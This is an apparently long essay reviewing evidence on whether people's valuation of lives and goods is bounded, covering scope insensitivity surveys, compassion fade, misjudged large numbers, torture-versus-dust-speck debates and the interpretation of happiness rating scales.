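The average offer rose by a factor of 1.1, which fits the saturating example best but doesn't establish that there is a ceiling. A power function with an exponent of 0.02 predicts the same rise and has no upper limit. A logarithm also fits if people offer a base amount merely because birds are in danger. For example, $67 plus $4 for each tenfold increase in birds gives offers of about $80, $84 and $88. The survey rules out little more than a linear response or a steep curve over this range.

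### Pricing an image

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that the answers express the strength of a feeling in dollars and don't come from a curve. The question probably makes people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and this image produces the feeling. The number of birds isn't part of the image, so it has little effect unless something draws attention to it.

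A study of 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon, has been cited as evidence that the amounts people say they would pay express their feelings. The 1,441 participants were visitors to a San Francisco museum. Each used only one of four measures: how much they would pay, how strongly they would support government action, how important the problem was, or how satisfying it would be to contribute. The issues ranked in much the same order on all four measures. The ranking by money correlated at 0.84 with the rankings by political support and by expected satisfaction, and at 0.76 with the ranking by importance.

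Kahneman and colleagues also cite other surveys in which people responded weakly to quantity. British respondents offered only 29 per cent more for a road safety programme that would prevent three times as many injuries. In a study of risks from chlorinated drinking water, offers rose from $3.78 to $15.23 when the annual death rate rose about 600-fold, so the response was neither flat nor proportional. A power function with an exponent of about 0.22 would fit both figures, but so would many other curves.

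Even when people notice quantity, their judgements may not follow a value function. In unpublished research by Kahneman and Ritov, people read that the population of a species in a nature preserve had fallen by a certain percentage, and said how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to restoring it. If people had assigned a value to each animal, a larger decline should have widened the gap between contributions for popular and unpopular species. Instead, a larger decline added about the same amount for every species. People seemed to add the size of the decline to the species' appeal rather than multiply the two.

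Someone whose value for birds levels off and someone who puts a price on a mental image of a bird would answer a follow-up question differently. Suppose 200,000 birds live at 100 ponds, with 2,000 at each. The first person might pay $80 to protect one pond, but then only $8 for the other 99. The second would offer about $80 for any pond, because each question calls up the same image. The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues turned this difference into an "add-up" test. The price of two parts together should equal the price of the first part plus the price of the second for someone who already has the first, apart from the effect of having less money left.

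According to Kahneman and colleagues, surveys regularly fail this test. In one of their examples, people said they would pay $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when asked about that alone. When other people first priced environmental protection in general and then divided the amount among programmes, oil spills received 29 cents. Carson replies that economic theory predicts lower prices for goods further down a list, because people have already spent money on partial substitutes. That could explain some of the drop, but it's hard to believe it explains a drop of more than 99 per cent.

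### Surveys that find more sensitivity

Carson concedes that the bird survey supports insensitivity to scope if one accepts evidence from a quick shopping-mall questionnaire, but he blames the design. A few very large offers also obscured the pattern. When he left out the extreme offers, the average rose by about $8.50 for each percentage point of the bird population saved, from a starting point of about $47.

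Schkade and Payne repeated the survey with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered, which made them work more slowly. Their average offers for the three numbers of birds were $84, $62 and $122. After Carson dropped the six largest offers, the averages were $38, $45 and $61. These rise steadily, but only by 58 per cent for a hundred times as many birds, and the rise depends partly on which offers he dropped.

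Carson also lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly more for a larger good, such as more farmland preserved or fewer deaths in car accidents. He questions one of the most widely repeated examples of insensitivity, the claim that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to save the fish in all Ontario's lakes than in one small region. The original graph shows a difference of about 50 per cent. When people offer no more for a larger programme, they may doubt that it would work. In one survey, respondents offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve three-quarters of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible.

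These studies are good evidence against a flat response in general. They provide little evidence about the shape of the response, because most of them test only whether offers rise with quantity. With a large enough sample, an exponent of 0.1 passes that test as well as an exponent of 1. So Carson may be right that people respond to quantity, and Kahneman and colleagues may also be right that people respond too weakly for their answers to be prices of quantities.

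Researchers later debated how large a response is large enough. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) reply to critics who in 2012 had proposed criteria for judging this and shown that nearly all earlier surveys lacked the data needed to apply them. The measured responses vary widely. In one survey, people offered 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in four western states than to protect one. In another, which Carson reanalysed, the average offer was $28.54 for one large area and $78.90 for all 57, an increase of 176 per cent.

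### The same number of lives in different camps

People's judgements of a life-saving programme sometimes depend on how many people will remain in danger as well as on how many it would save. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 54 students to imagine that they governed a small country and had to choose between programmes of about equal cost. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

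The students compared each camp separately with a transport programme and an employment programme, on a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. When the researchers asked them to compare the two camps directly, 44 per cent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42 per cent had no preference and 14 per cent preferred the larger camp.

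Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues use the term "psychophysical numbing" for people's tendency to give each further life less weight as the number of lives at stake rises. They explain it with prospect theory's curved value function, which assigns more value to reducing deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 than from 99,000 to 98,000.

The students might instead have responded to the proportion of people saved. A second experiment helps to separate the two explanations. In it, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The camps differed in size and in how much of their water need was already being met. The plane would meet a further 45 per cent of the need in the small camps and a further 2 per cent in the large ones.

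If 1,500 people are 45 per cent of the victims in a small camp and 2 per cent in a large one, the camps have about 3,300 and 75,000 victims. We can then work out what a curved value for deaths would predict. The last column uses the square root of the number of deaths as an example:

| Camp | Need already met | Deaths without the plane | Deaths with the plane | Reduction in badness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
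| Small | 5% | 3,170 | 1,670 | 15 |
| Small | 50% | 1,670 | 170 | 28 |
| Large | 5% | 71,250 | 69,750 | 3 |
| Large | 93% | 5,250 | 3,750 | 11 |

On this curve, the amount of earlier aid should matter about 70 per cent as much as the size of the camp, and a logarithmic curve gives a similar figure. Earlier aid mattered only about a quarter as much as camp size. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average benefit rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. It was 5.73 where most of the possible aid had already arrived and 5.27 where little had. Students would send the plane to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large camps 59 per cent of the time, and earlier aid made no significant difference to this decision.

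The proportion rule explains most of this pattern, since the plane met 45 per cent of the need in small camps and 2 per cent in large ones, regardless of how much aid had already arrived. The small effect of earlier aid suggests that the number of remaining deaths also influenced the students' judgements. The calculation is rough, because the students had no reason to work out the number of victims and may have used the rating scale unevenly.

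This matters for the inference to bounded values because a proportion can't exceed 100 per cent. Judgements that follow proportions are therefore bounded, but they don't express a limit on the value of lives. Someone who always judged by proportion would rather save nine people out of ten than a million out of two million.

Most people abandon the rule when they can see the numbers together. In a third experiment, 165 students imagined running a foundation that could give $10 million for the treatment of a disease. They first said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve the money. For 65 per cent of them, this number was higher for diseases that killed more people. The median answer in this group was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28 per cent required the same number for every disease, and their median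 answer was 100.

The same students then saw three treatments side by side. The first would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, the second 15,000 of 160,000 and the third 20,000 of 290,000. Most ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16 per cent ranked them by the proportion. Ranking 20,000 above 15,000 means that the value placed on saving lives doesn't fall between those numbers, but it is consistent with any value that keeps rising, including one that approaches a ceiling.

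### The shape of the curve for deaths

Other researchers have asked people directly how bad different numbers of deaths seem. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe experiments by Summers and others in which judgements of the death tolls of wars followed a power function with an exponent of 0.32. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as bad. The paper says three times, but that would require an exponent of 0.5. When the researchers presented the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so judgements increased almost in proportion to deaths. Both versions describe the same wars, so the compression must depend on how people read the figures.

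Data from outside the laboratory also show compression. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* compares tweets with the daily number of deaths in several countries. The statistically significant exponents were between 0.085 and 0.36, which rules out a linear response over the range of daily deaths in those countries. Tweets may follow news and novelty as well as concern, so the exponents don't isolate the value of lives.

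*The Risks We Dread* provides some evidence for a saturating curve. In four experiments, people imagined a disease, a release of poisonous fumes or an earthquake that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated their fear from 0 to 10. In all four, fear was significantly higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but not significantly higher for 1,000 than for 100. In the first experiment, going from 10 to 100 deaths raised the rating by 1.4 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowered it by 0.04, each with a standard error of about 0.55.

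A logarithmic curve predicts two equal steps. The first experiment alone can't rule out such a curve, because the difference between the steps is only about one and a half times the standard error of that difference. The same pattern appeared in four experiments, which makes a logarithmic curve less likely. Even so, fear of a disaster in one's own town includes fear for oneself and one's family, which could reach its maximum long before concern for strangers does. The rating scale also has a maximum, which could make the ratings level off.

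A study with a much wider range of numbers found no levelling off. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 British residents to imagine being a minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to prevent deaths from floods. For projects in Britain, average spending was about £13,200 to save one person, £14,900 to save five, £23,100 to save 32 and £76,100 to save 10,812.

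Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler describe the increase as logarithmic, which means every tenfold increase in lives should add the same amount of spending. But each tenfold increase added about £6,600 between one life and 32, and about £21,000 between 32 and 10,812. A power function with an exponent of about 0.2 fits better. The difference could be due to chance in so small a group, but the averages rule out a linear increase and show no sign of a ceiling below 10,000 lives. They can't show what happens above that number, because the budget capped spending.

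### From one victim to several

*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes compassion that levels off as the number of victims rises from compassion that declines. A decline is harder to reconcile with any ordinary idea of value, because it makes saving more people worth less than saving fewer. Evidence for a decline comes mostly from donations to identifiable children.

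Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, showed Swedish students a photograph and description of a hungry seven-year-old girl, a hungry nine-year-old boy, or both children together. On average, 208 students said they would give 37.7 of a possible 70 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. Students who saw one child also felt better about giving, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in donations.

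The decline was smaller with real money. Another 168 students, who had just earned 70 kronor, gave an average of 24.5 to one child and 21.5 to two. This difference is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which checks for a decline but not an increase. In another experiment, 107 students each saw one, two and eight children on different trials. Their average donation was 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and even less for eight. Activity in a facial muscle used for smiling, which Västfjäll and colleagues took as a sign of positive feeling, also declined.

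A donated krona buys the same amount of food whether one child eats it or two share it, so a donor who valued every child equally would have no clear reason to give more to two. Equal donations for one child and for two would therefore have been consistent with valuing lives linearly, and only the decline needs another explanation.

An earlier experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov is a better test in this respect. They asked people to contribute to medical treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. Both appeals needed the same sum, so a contribution to the group could help save eight times as many children. People gave far more to the single child and reported more distress. If these donations expressed the value of the children's lives, eight lives would be worth less than one. But Västfjäll and colleagues also reversed the fade by describing several children as a single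 unit, which changed neither the number of children nor their need.

The British participants who imagined being ministers also show why weaker feelings need not mean that people value lives less. These 25 people lay in a brain scanner and read headlines about real people at risk, from one to tens of thousands, and then learned whether those people had lived or died. Some brain responses to people at risk in Britain declined as the number grew. Responses to people abroad were low for a single person, higher for moderate numbers and low again for the largest. Responses to possible financial losses rose with the amount.

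The participants' spending on lives increased over much the same range in which their brain responses declined. If both reflected one value function, they should have moved in the same direction. Participants made no decisions about the people in the headlines during the scanner task, so their brain responses may reflect attention or vividness more than any judgement of worth.

### Feeling, calculation and comparison

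In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich suggest that the curve depends on whether people value things by feeling or by calculation. People who rely on feeling respond strongly to the difference between nothing and something, but hardly at all to further increases, so value is almost a step function. People who calculate are more evenly sensitive to quantity. In one experiment, participants saw pictures of the pandas they could help, and their donations for one panda and for four did not differ significantly. This is evidence against a linear response when people rely on feeling, but the comparison did not test larger numbers, and almost any sufficiently shallow curve would fit the result.

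*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* suggests a reason for the step, arguing that feelings are better at ranking things than at measuring how far apart they are. This would help explain why people who rely on feeling neglect quantity. It would also make their answers poor evidence about whether value is bounded, since a bounded and an unbounded function can give the same ranking.

Hsee, Xiao and Rottenstreich add two influences in *When is more better?*. People are less sensitive to a quantity when it is hard to judge as large or small on its own, and when they see only one option at a time. Both conditions applied to the bird survey. Someone who sees only the figure of 20,000 has little idea whether that is a lot of birds until they can compare it with 2,000 and 200,000.

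Comparison can even reverse a ranking. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 people how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to the protection of coral reefs, or to work on a cancer that affects elderly people. When rated first, before people had heard of the other problem, the reefs scored 3.54 and the cancer 2.84. When rated second, with an instruction to consider both problems, the reefs scored 3.24 and the cancer 4.18. People apparently judged the first problem against others of its own kind. The reefs seemed serious for an environmental problem and the cancer minor for a health problem, but when people considered both, they put human health first.

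Surveys that ask the same person about several quantities nearly always find that people say they would pay more for larger ones. Critics suspect that people give larger answers for larger amounts just to be consistent. Carson's counterexample is a survey about Mono Lake in California. People valued a first rise in the water level highly and a second rise even more, but they valued a third much less, though they thought it would cost more. The third rise would have toppled many of the mineral towers the lake is famous for. At least in this survey, people were considering the effects of the higher water.

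### The death tolls people remember

People's judgements also depend on what they have seen before they enter the laboratory. In the British Academy Review (2010), the psychologist Christopher Olivola describes a theory that he and Namika Sagara published in 2009. It applies decision by sampling, which had been applied to sums of money, to human deaths. According to *Searching Choices*, the shock of a death toll is the proportion of remembered tolls that it equals or exceeds.

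Suppose one person remembers disasters with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 60 and 400 deaths. Disasters with 500 and 50,000 deaths both exceed all eight, so both have the maximum shock of 1. Another person remembers disasters with 2, 10, 90, 700, 2,000, 9,000, 30,000 and 100,000 deaths. For this person, a disaster with 500 deaths exceeds three of the eight and has a shock of 0.375, while one with 50,000 exceeds seven and has a shock of 0.875.

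Most deadly events kill few people and very few kill many, so an event's rank by death toll rises quickly at first and then slowly as deaths increase. For example, if 1/n of events killed more than n people, the shock of n deaths, measured by this rank, would be about 1 − 1/n. This saturating curve has the same form as one of the efficient codes for numbers. It has a ceiling because great disasters are rare, even if people place no limit on how bad a disaster can be.

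Olivola and Sagara tested the theory by surveying people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. As death tolls rose, sensitivity to further deaths diminished more in Japan and the United States, where large disasters are less common. The four countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone is weak evidence. But the researchers also found in an experiment that changing the death tolls participants saw altered the risks they would take when lives were at stake. Olivola concludes that the results challenge the idea that a stable function determines how people value lives.

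### Whether any of these curves is a value function

If a person has a single value function for lives, two descriptions of the same facts should lead to the same judgement. The judgements of wars fail this test, because the exponent is 0.32 for total deaths and 0.99, or practically no compression, for deaths per day. Anyone inferring a bound from the first exponent would need to explain why it is a better measure of how people value lives than the second.

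Perhaps the answers that deserve the most weight are those people give when they see the numbers side by side and have a reason to calculate, because they are then at least using the relevant facts. Under these conditions, most students in the study of disease treatments chose to save the most lives, and people in Hsee and Rottenstreich's experiments who calculated responded more evenly to quantity. These results favour a curve closer to a straight line, but they don't establish that it is straight or that it has no ceiling, because the numbers were modest and a ranking of treatments doesn't show how much better one is than another. People may also calculate because they think the experimenter expects it.

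Actions don't necessarily reveal what people value more reliably than answers to questionnaires do, because large donations can follow the wrong number. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* reports that the money given after natural disasters depends on how many people died, not on how many survivors were affected, although only survivors can benefit from the aid. A curve fitted to these donations would relate generosity to deaths that the money can't prevent, so it would not measure the value of helping more people.

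Choices between gambles define decision utility, but most of the studies here used ratings, prices or donations, which don't determine it. Olivola and Sagara studied risky choices about lives and found that they changed with the death tolls people had recently seen. Anyone deriving a bound from such choices would have to say which death tolls a person should have in mind when making them.

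## Judgements about numbers too large to picture

A limit on value could lie far above any number in these experiments, so judgements about enormous numbers are more relevant. Philosophers have relied heavily on such judgements. How far we should trust them depends partly on how well people understand the size of these numbers.

### A million halfway to a billion

On a line from one thousand to one billion, a million belongs almost at the left end, because a billion is a thousand millions. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked American adults to place numbers of this size on a line. About half spaced them linearly, and nearly all the others put a million about halfway along. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise* (Guay, Chandler and colleagues, 2016) gives the share who made this error as 40 per cent, and Nautilus' *How to Understand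 Extreme Numbers* as about 35 per cent.

A logarithmic scale also has a million exactly in the middle, since the three numbers are 10³, 10⁶ and 10⁹. But the people who put a million there spaced the other numbers evenly within each half of the line, which a logarithm doesn't predict:

| Number | Correct position along the line | Logarithmic scale | Even spacing within each half |
|---|---|---|---|
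| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 45% | 25% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 67% | 50.5% |
| 500 million | 50% | 95% | 75% |

Landy and colleagues suggest that these people treat "thousand, million, billion, trillion" as an evenly spaced list, like "one, two, three, four". The resulting curve is two straight lines that meet at a million, where the space for each extra unit shrinks by a factor of a thousand. A logarithmic curve, by contrast, bends most among the smallest numbers, as the Mundurucu's answers roughly did. If number words cause the bend at a million, Japanese speakers' curves should bend at ten thousand and a hundred million, where Japanese introduces new words.

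In a follow-up, *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar (2017) found that the estimates of most or all participants jumped near the boundaries between number words. Inaccurate participants shifted their answers towards the middle of each category, while accurate ones exaggerated the differences within it. Number words therefore seem to influence even people who know roughly where a million belongs.

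Psychologists still disagree about how to explain number-line estimates. Qin, Kim and Opfer (2024), in their review *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation*, conclude that a shift from logarithmic to linear spacing best explains performance across the various tasks. But a curve that looks logarithmic need not come from a logarithmic mental scale. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) produced such curves in adults just by writing numbers in unfamiliar formats, over ranges that adults can usually space linearly.

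Brief instruction can reduce the error. Guay and colleagues gave students a five-foot string, told them that a billion bacteria would fit along it side by side, and asked them to shade the length that a million would cover. The students shaded about 15 centimetres on average, but the correct length was 1.5 millimetres. (The premise is wrong by a factor of several hundred or more, because bacteria are typically about a micrometre wide, so a billion would stretch for about a kilometre.) The instructor then had the students fold the string in half to show where 500 million belonged, and explained that a million was a five-hundredth of that half.

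The researchers tested 52 students and assigned half of them to this ten-minute exercise. Both groups placed numbers more accurately afterwards and still did so eight weeks later. The exercise group improved more, but not significantly, which suggests that practice with the number line was enough to correct many of the errors. Before the exercise, 30 per cent of students with large number-line errors rated a 5 per cent cut to a government budget as having a large or huge impact, compared with less than 10 per cent of the more accurate students. Only the exercise group's ratings changed afterwards, falling by three-quarters of a standard deviation.

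Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016), in *Dealing with Big Numbers*, had students draw a series of metre-long time lines, the first covering their own lives and the last covering the 4.6-billion-year history of the Earth. On each new line, they marked where all the earlier ones would fit. This improved their estimates of long times, and a similar exercise improved their estimates of distances. The learning also carried over to numbers associated with events and objects.

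These errors are evidence that people misjudge large numbers, but not that their sense of number has an upper limit. The experimenter set the end of the line. If people place each new number word an equal step above the last, their scale keeps rising as long as they have new words.

### Torture and dust specks

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked his readers to choose between fifty years of torture for one person and a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people. He specified that the specks had no further effects, such as car crashes. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, threes. The top four threes alone give a number with 3.6 trillion digits.

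Yudkowsky argued for choosing the torture over the dust specks, but many readers disagreed. In the continuing dispute, *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends his side.

To see how the dispute bears on bounds, suppose that one scale measures both harms. Let T be the badness of the torture and b(n) the badness of n specks. Someone who thinks that no number of specks could be worse than the torture believes that b(n) never exceeds T. If every extra speck makes things slightly worse, b(n) must keep rising below a ceiling, as

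b(n) = T × n/(n + N)

does for any positive constant N. This is a bound on the badness of specks, not on badness in general, because a million tortures could still be a million times as bad as one. Someone could also reject the single scale and say that torture has priority over specks, whatever their number. The badness of specks could then grow forever without ever outweighing torture.

Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in population ethics, raises a similar question about goods. It is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Many philosophers reject it. If they measure value on a single scale, they must then accept that the total value of lives barely worth living can't exceed some fixed amount, however many there are.

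### The case for discounting these intuitions

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome argues that nobody should trust intuitions about tens of billions of people. He compares these intuitions to a bridge-builder's judgement. People with long experience of wood could tell by eye whether a log would hold, but they needed engineering to cross wide rivers with steel and concrete. He thinks judgements about very large numbers similarly require theory.

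Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, sets out the argument in terms of hangnails instead of dust specks. The choice is between two years of torture for one person and a very large number of hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can't imagine very large numbers in the way that this comparison requires.
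2. Their intuitions about the comparison are reliable only if they can.
3. So their intuitions about it are unreliable.

It takes about 525,000 of these minute-long pains to fill a year. Someone who tries to imagine billions of years of them may be imagining only a few hundred, and so underestimate how bad they are in total.

The number-line studies give the first premise some support. A person who puts a million halfway to a billion treats a billion as if it were about two million. But about half the adults avoided this error, and placing a billion correctly on a line is still far from imagining a billion pains.

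Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, discusses a related example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, which compares two lives of 32 million years. One contains two years of torture, and the other contains a mild hangnail pain throughout. Norcross suggests that people may underestimate the hangnail because they can't imagine even a lifetime of it, and may overestimate the torture because two years is a large part of an ordinary life. Two years is the same fraction of 32 million years as 2.6 minutes is of eighty years.

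The point about the hangnail is more convincing. Two years of torture contain the same amount of pain however long the rest of the life is, so judging them as a proportion of it risks repeating the students' mistake about the refugee camps. Norcross also suggests spreading the torture out, at ten seconds every five years, for the same two-year total. He thinks the torture would then clearly not seem worse than the hangnail. But ten seconds of torture followed by five years of relief may be much less bad than the same ten seconds in the middle of a two-year ordeal.

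Michael Huemer applies the sceptical argument to population ethics. In his 2008 paper *In defence of repugnance*, he argues that several factors may distort the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. He also thinks this intuition is the only case against the conclusion, while four lines of argument support the conclusion. If he is right, the intuition has to outweigh those arguments by itself, and doubts about how people imagine large numbers weaken it.

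### Similar verdicts at smaller numbers

Pummer accepts, for the sake of argument, that people can't imagine such numbers. He asks what they would think if they could, and tries to infer the answer from numbers they can imagine. Many people are confident that two years of torture is worse than four years of hangnail pains. They are just as confident when the hangnail pains last 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years. If some larger number would change their minds, he argues, their confidence should start to fall as the number rises. Since it doesn't, they probably wouldn't change their minds at any number.

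He thinks we can imagine these quantities by picturing, for example, 16 people who each have a year of hangnails. Spreading the pains across more people, so that each person has only one, should make them seem no worse.

This is a good reason to doubt that the verdict comes entirely from a failure of imagination. It is a weaker reason to expect the same verdict at every number, because someone who thinks the badness of hangnails has no limit could also be equally confident throughout the series. Suppose that a minute of torture is a million times as bad as a minute of hangnail pain, and that badness adds up. The hangnails then become worse than the torture only after two million years. Since 128 years is less than a hundredth of one per cent of that time, this person has hardly any reason to be less confident at 128 years than at four.

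Steady confidence might also mean that people are ignoring the number, as the shoppers in the bird survey seem to have done. Pummer's readers see the numbers side by side, which usually makes people more sensitive to quantity, but they may still be comparing an image of torture with an image of a sore finger.

Pummer considers an argument in the opposite direction. Many people would agree that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture. If they stayed just as confident as both sides grew in proportion, they should eventually conclude that enough hangnail pains are worse than two years of torture. But he thinks many people lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. At one minute, there are 600,000 hangnail pains, or a little over a year's worth, which he considers imaginable.

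This change of mind may be due to the torture rather than the hangnails. A minute of torture could be far more than sixty times as bad as one second because pain and fear build up. A better test would compare 600,000 hangnails with one second of torture for each of sixty people. If people still changed their minds, that would be stronger evidence that they think the badness of hangnails levels off.

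### Reasoning without a picture

People can often reach conclusions about a large number without imagining it. Pummer points out that we know seven billion hangnail pains are worse than 100,000, because more pain is worse when everything else is equal. Comparing hangnails with torture requires a further principle about how many small harms can outweigh a great one.

Norcross tries to derive the answer from a series of easier comparisons. He argues that enough mutilations are worse than one death, and that enough broken ankles are worse than some number of more serious injuries. He also argues that many sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and that enough mild headaches are worse than those sprains. "Worse than" is transitive if A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C. If it is transitive, then some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

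Someone who believes in bounds can accept the comparisons with a single injury but reject the series. Suppose that no number of sprains can be more than twice as bad as one broken ankle. Enough sprains are then worse than one broken ankle, but no number of sprains is worse than three broken ankles. The series requires the stronger assumption that enough small harms can outweigh any number of slightly greater ones. This seems plausible for ankles, but someone who thinks the badness of small harms is bounded would reject it.

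In a later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross argues from small risks. It seems better for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death than for each of them to have a headache for a day. If they all run the risk, five of them will die on average, and it is better for one person to die than five. Norcross concludes that it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have headaches. A reader can follow this argument without picturing five million headaches, because it compares one headache with one small risk for each person.

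The argument assumes that a risk worth taking for each person is also worth taking for the whole group, which critics of adding up harms can dispute. In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) challenges Norcross's reasoning in general. He argues that the main argument that enough very small harms can outweigh any harm relies on a false assumption, and that the analogy meant to make this conclusion less counterintuitive is dubious.

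Even if Norcross is right, his argument doesn't show that badness has no limit. By the same reasoning, five billion headaches are worse than a thousand deaths, so as the number of deaths grows, enough headaches can match their total badness. Both totals could still approach the same limit.

Reasoning from principles also relies partly on intuition. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky credits Paul Gowder with pointing out that utilitarianism itself depends on intuition. Broome's advice to rely on theory therefore doesn't settle which intuitions should support the theory. Intuitions about moderate numbers of people seem a better starting point than intuitions about 3^^^3, because errors about size affect them less.

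### Which way the errors point

People may misjudge the torture as well as the number of specks. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* argues that people who aren't suffering tend to underestimate how bad extreme suffering is. Norcross writes that he has experienced nothing worse than injuries such as a broken wrist and torn ligaments. Correcting this error would make the torture seem worse, and we can't assume that correcting the error about number would make the specks seem worse by a larger amount. But if harms simply add up, underestimating the torture by any finite factor only raises the number of specks needed to outweigh it.

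The Center for Reducing Suffering also objects that studies of scope insensitivity compare different amounts of the same harm. These studies give reason to think that people undervalue the second thousand victims of a disease, but they don't show that enough mild discomfort can outweigh agony. In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) likewise argues that neither scope insensitivity nor the limits of the mind's basic number systems is a convincing reason to discount intuitions about large numbers.

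These objections limit the sceptical argument, but they don't make an intuition about 3^^^3 people as trustworthy as one about ten. If we discount such intuitions, the feeling that no number of specks could outweigh torture gives us little evidence that value is bounded. The same is true of reluctance to pay in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises an astronomically large benefit, to the extent that the reluctance depends on imagining the benefit.

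But discounting an intuition doesn't make its opposite true. The intuition that 3^^^3 specks must be worse than torture also involves a number nobody can imagine, so it deserves the same discount. Judgements about smaller numbers can't settle whether value is bounded either, because a value function with a high enough ceiling is almost a straight line over any range people can picture.

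## Pleasure, pain and the feeling that goodness levels off

Someone can understand that a billion is a thousand times a million and still think there is a limit to how good a life or a world can be. Evidence for such a limit would have to come from something other than judgements about numbers. Two possible sources are people's ratings of their own happiness and pain, and what they notice when they imagine a world getting better and better.

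### The top of a happiness scale

Surveys often ask people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, so the ratings have an upper limit even if happiness has none. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, sees no logical limit to how happy someone could be, and asks what people mean by a 10.

Plant suggests that respondents want researchers to understand them, so they interpret the scale as they expect other people to. The obvious choices are equal steps between the numbers, with 0 and 10 at the realistic limits of happiness. He compares this to a kettle that measures temperatures only up to 100 degrees. H₂O can be hotter than that, but the scale covers every temperature the kettle needs to measure. On this account, the meaning of a 10 depends on how happy people believe humans actually get, and it would be the same whether or not greater happiness was possible.

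The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a different interpretation in 2008. If a scale with equal steps had to cover every conceivable level of happiness, losing a job would hardly change a person's rating. Ng therefore suggested that the steps near the ends of the scale represent larger differences than those in the middle, so a person could keep getting happier without ever reaching 10. Plant replies that nobody could guess how a respondent had spaced the steps, which would defeat the purpose of answering. On either view, the fact that ratings stop at 10 isn't evidence that happiness has a limit.

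### Whether ratings are linear in feeling

Below the ceiling, the shape of the ratings could still be informative if equal steps in the ratings represented equal steps in feeling. Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, shows why this matters. Let h(y) be a person's actual happiness at income y, and let the reporting function r turn happiness into a rating. The rating is then R(y) = r(h(y)), and its curvature is

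R″(y) = r″(h) h′(y)² + r′(h) h″(y).

Many surveys find that reported happiness rises more and more slowly with income, which makes R″ negative. This could be because actual happiness levels off (h″ is negative) or because people become reluctant to move towards the top of the scale (r″ is negative). Suppose that happiness, h, equals income in thousands of dollars, and that people report 10h/(h + 20). Someone with $20,000 gives a rating of 5, someone with $60,000 gives 7.5 and someone with $180,000 gives 9. The ratings level off even though the third person is nine times as happy as the first.

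Oswald studied the shape of the reporting function using height, because he could check people's answers. He asked 219 students to mark how tall they felt, relative to their own sex, on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and then measured them. In the whole group, the marks rose slightly more slowly than height. When he analysed men and women separately, he found no significant departure from a straight line.

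People can't compare their feelings with other people's as they can their height, so the evidence Plant reviews for feelings is less direct. In a 1991 study by Bernard van Praag, people placed verbal labels from "very bad" to "very good" at roughly equal distances on a scale from 1 to 1,000. In 2017, Kristoffersen defended linear reporting by comparing life satisfaction ratings with mental health scores, but Plant doubts this would persuade a sceptic because it uses one subjective scale to check another.

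Plant gives more weight to a study by Alan Krueger and David Schkade, who asked people about their feelings twice, a week apart. The ratings changed by about the same amount at every part of the scale. Plant argues that if the scale were logarithmic, the same change in feeling would change the rating much less at the top than lower down. This argument assumes that feelings change by the same amount at every level. If happiness typically varied by 20 per cent from week to week, whatever its level, a logarithmic scale would also show equal changes. The same ambiguity arises with the linear and logarithmic codes for number.

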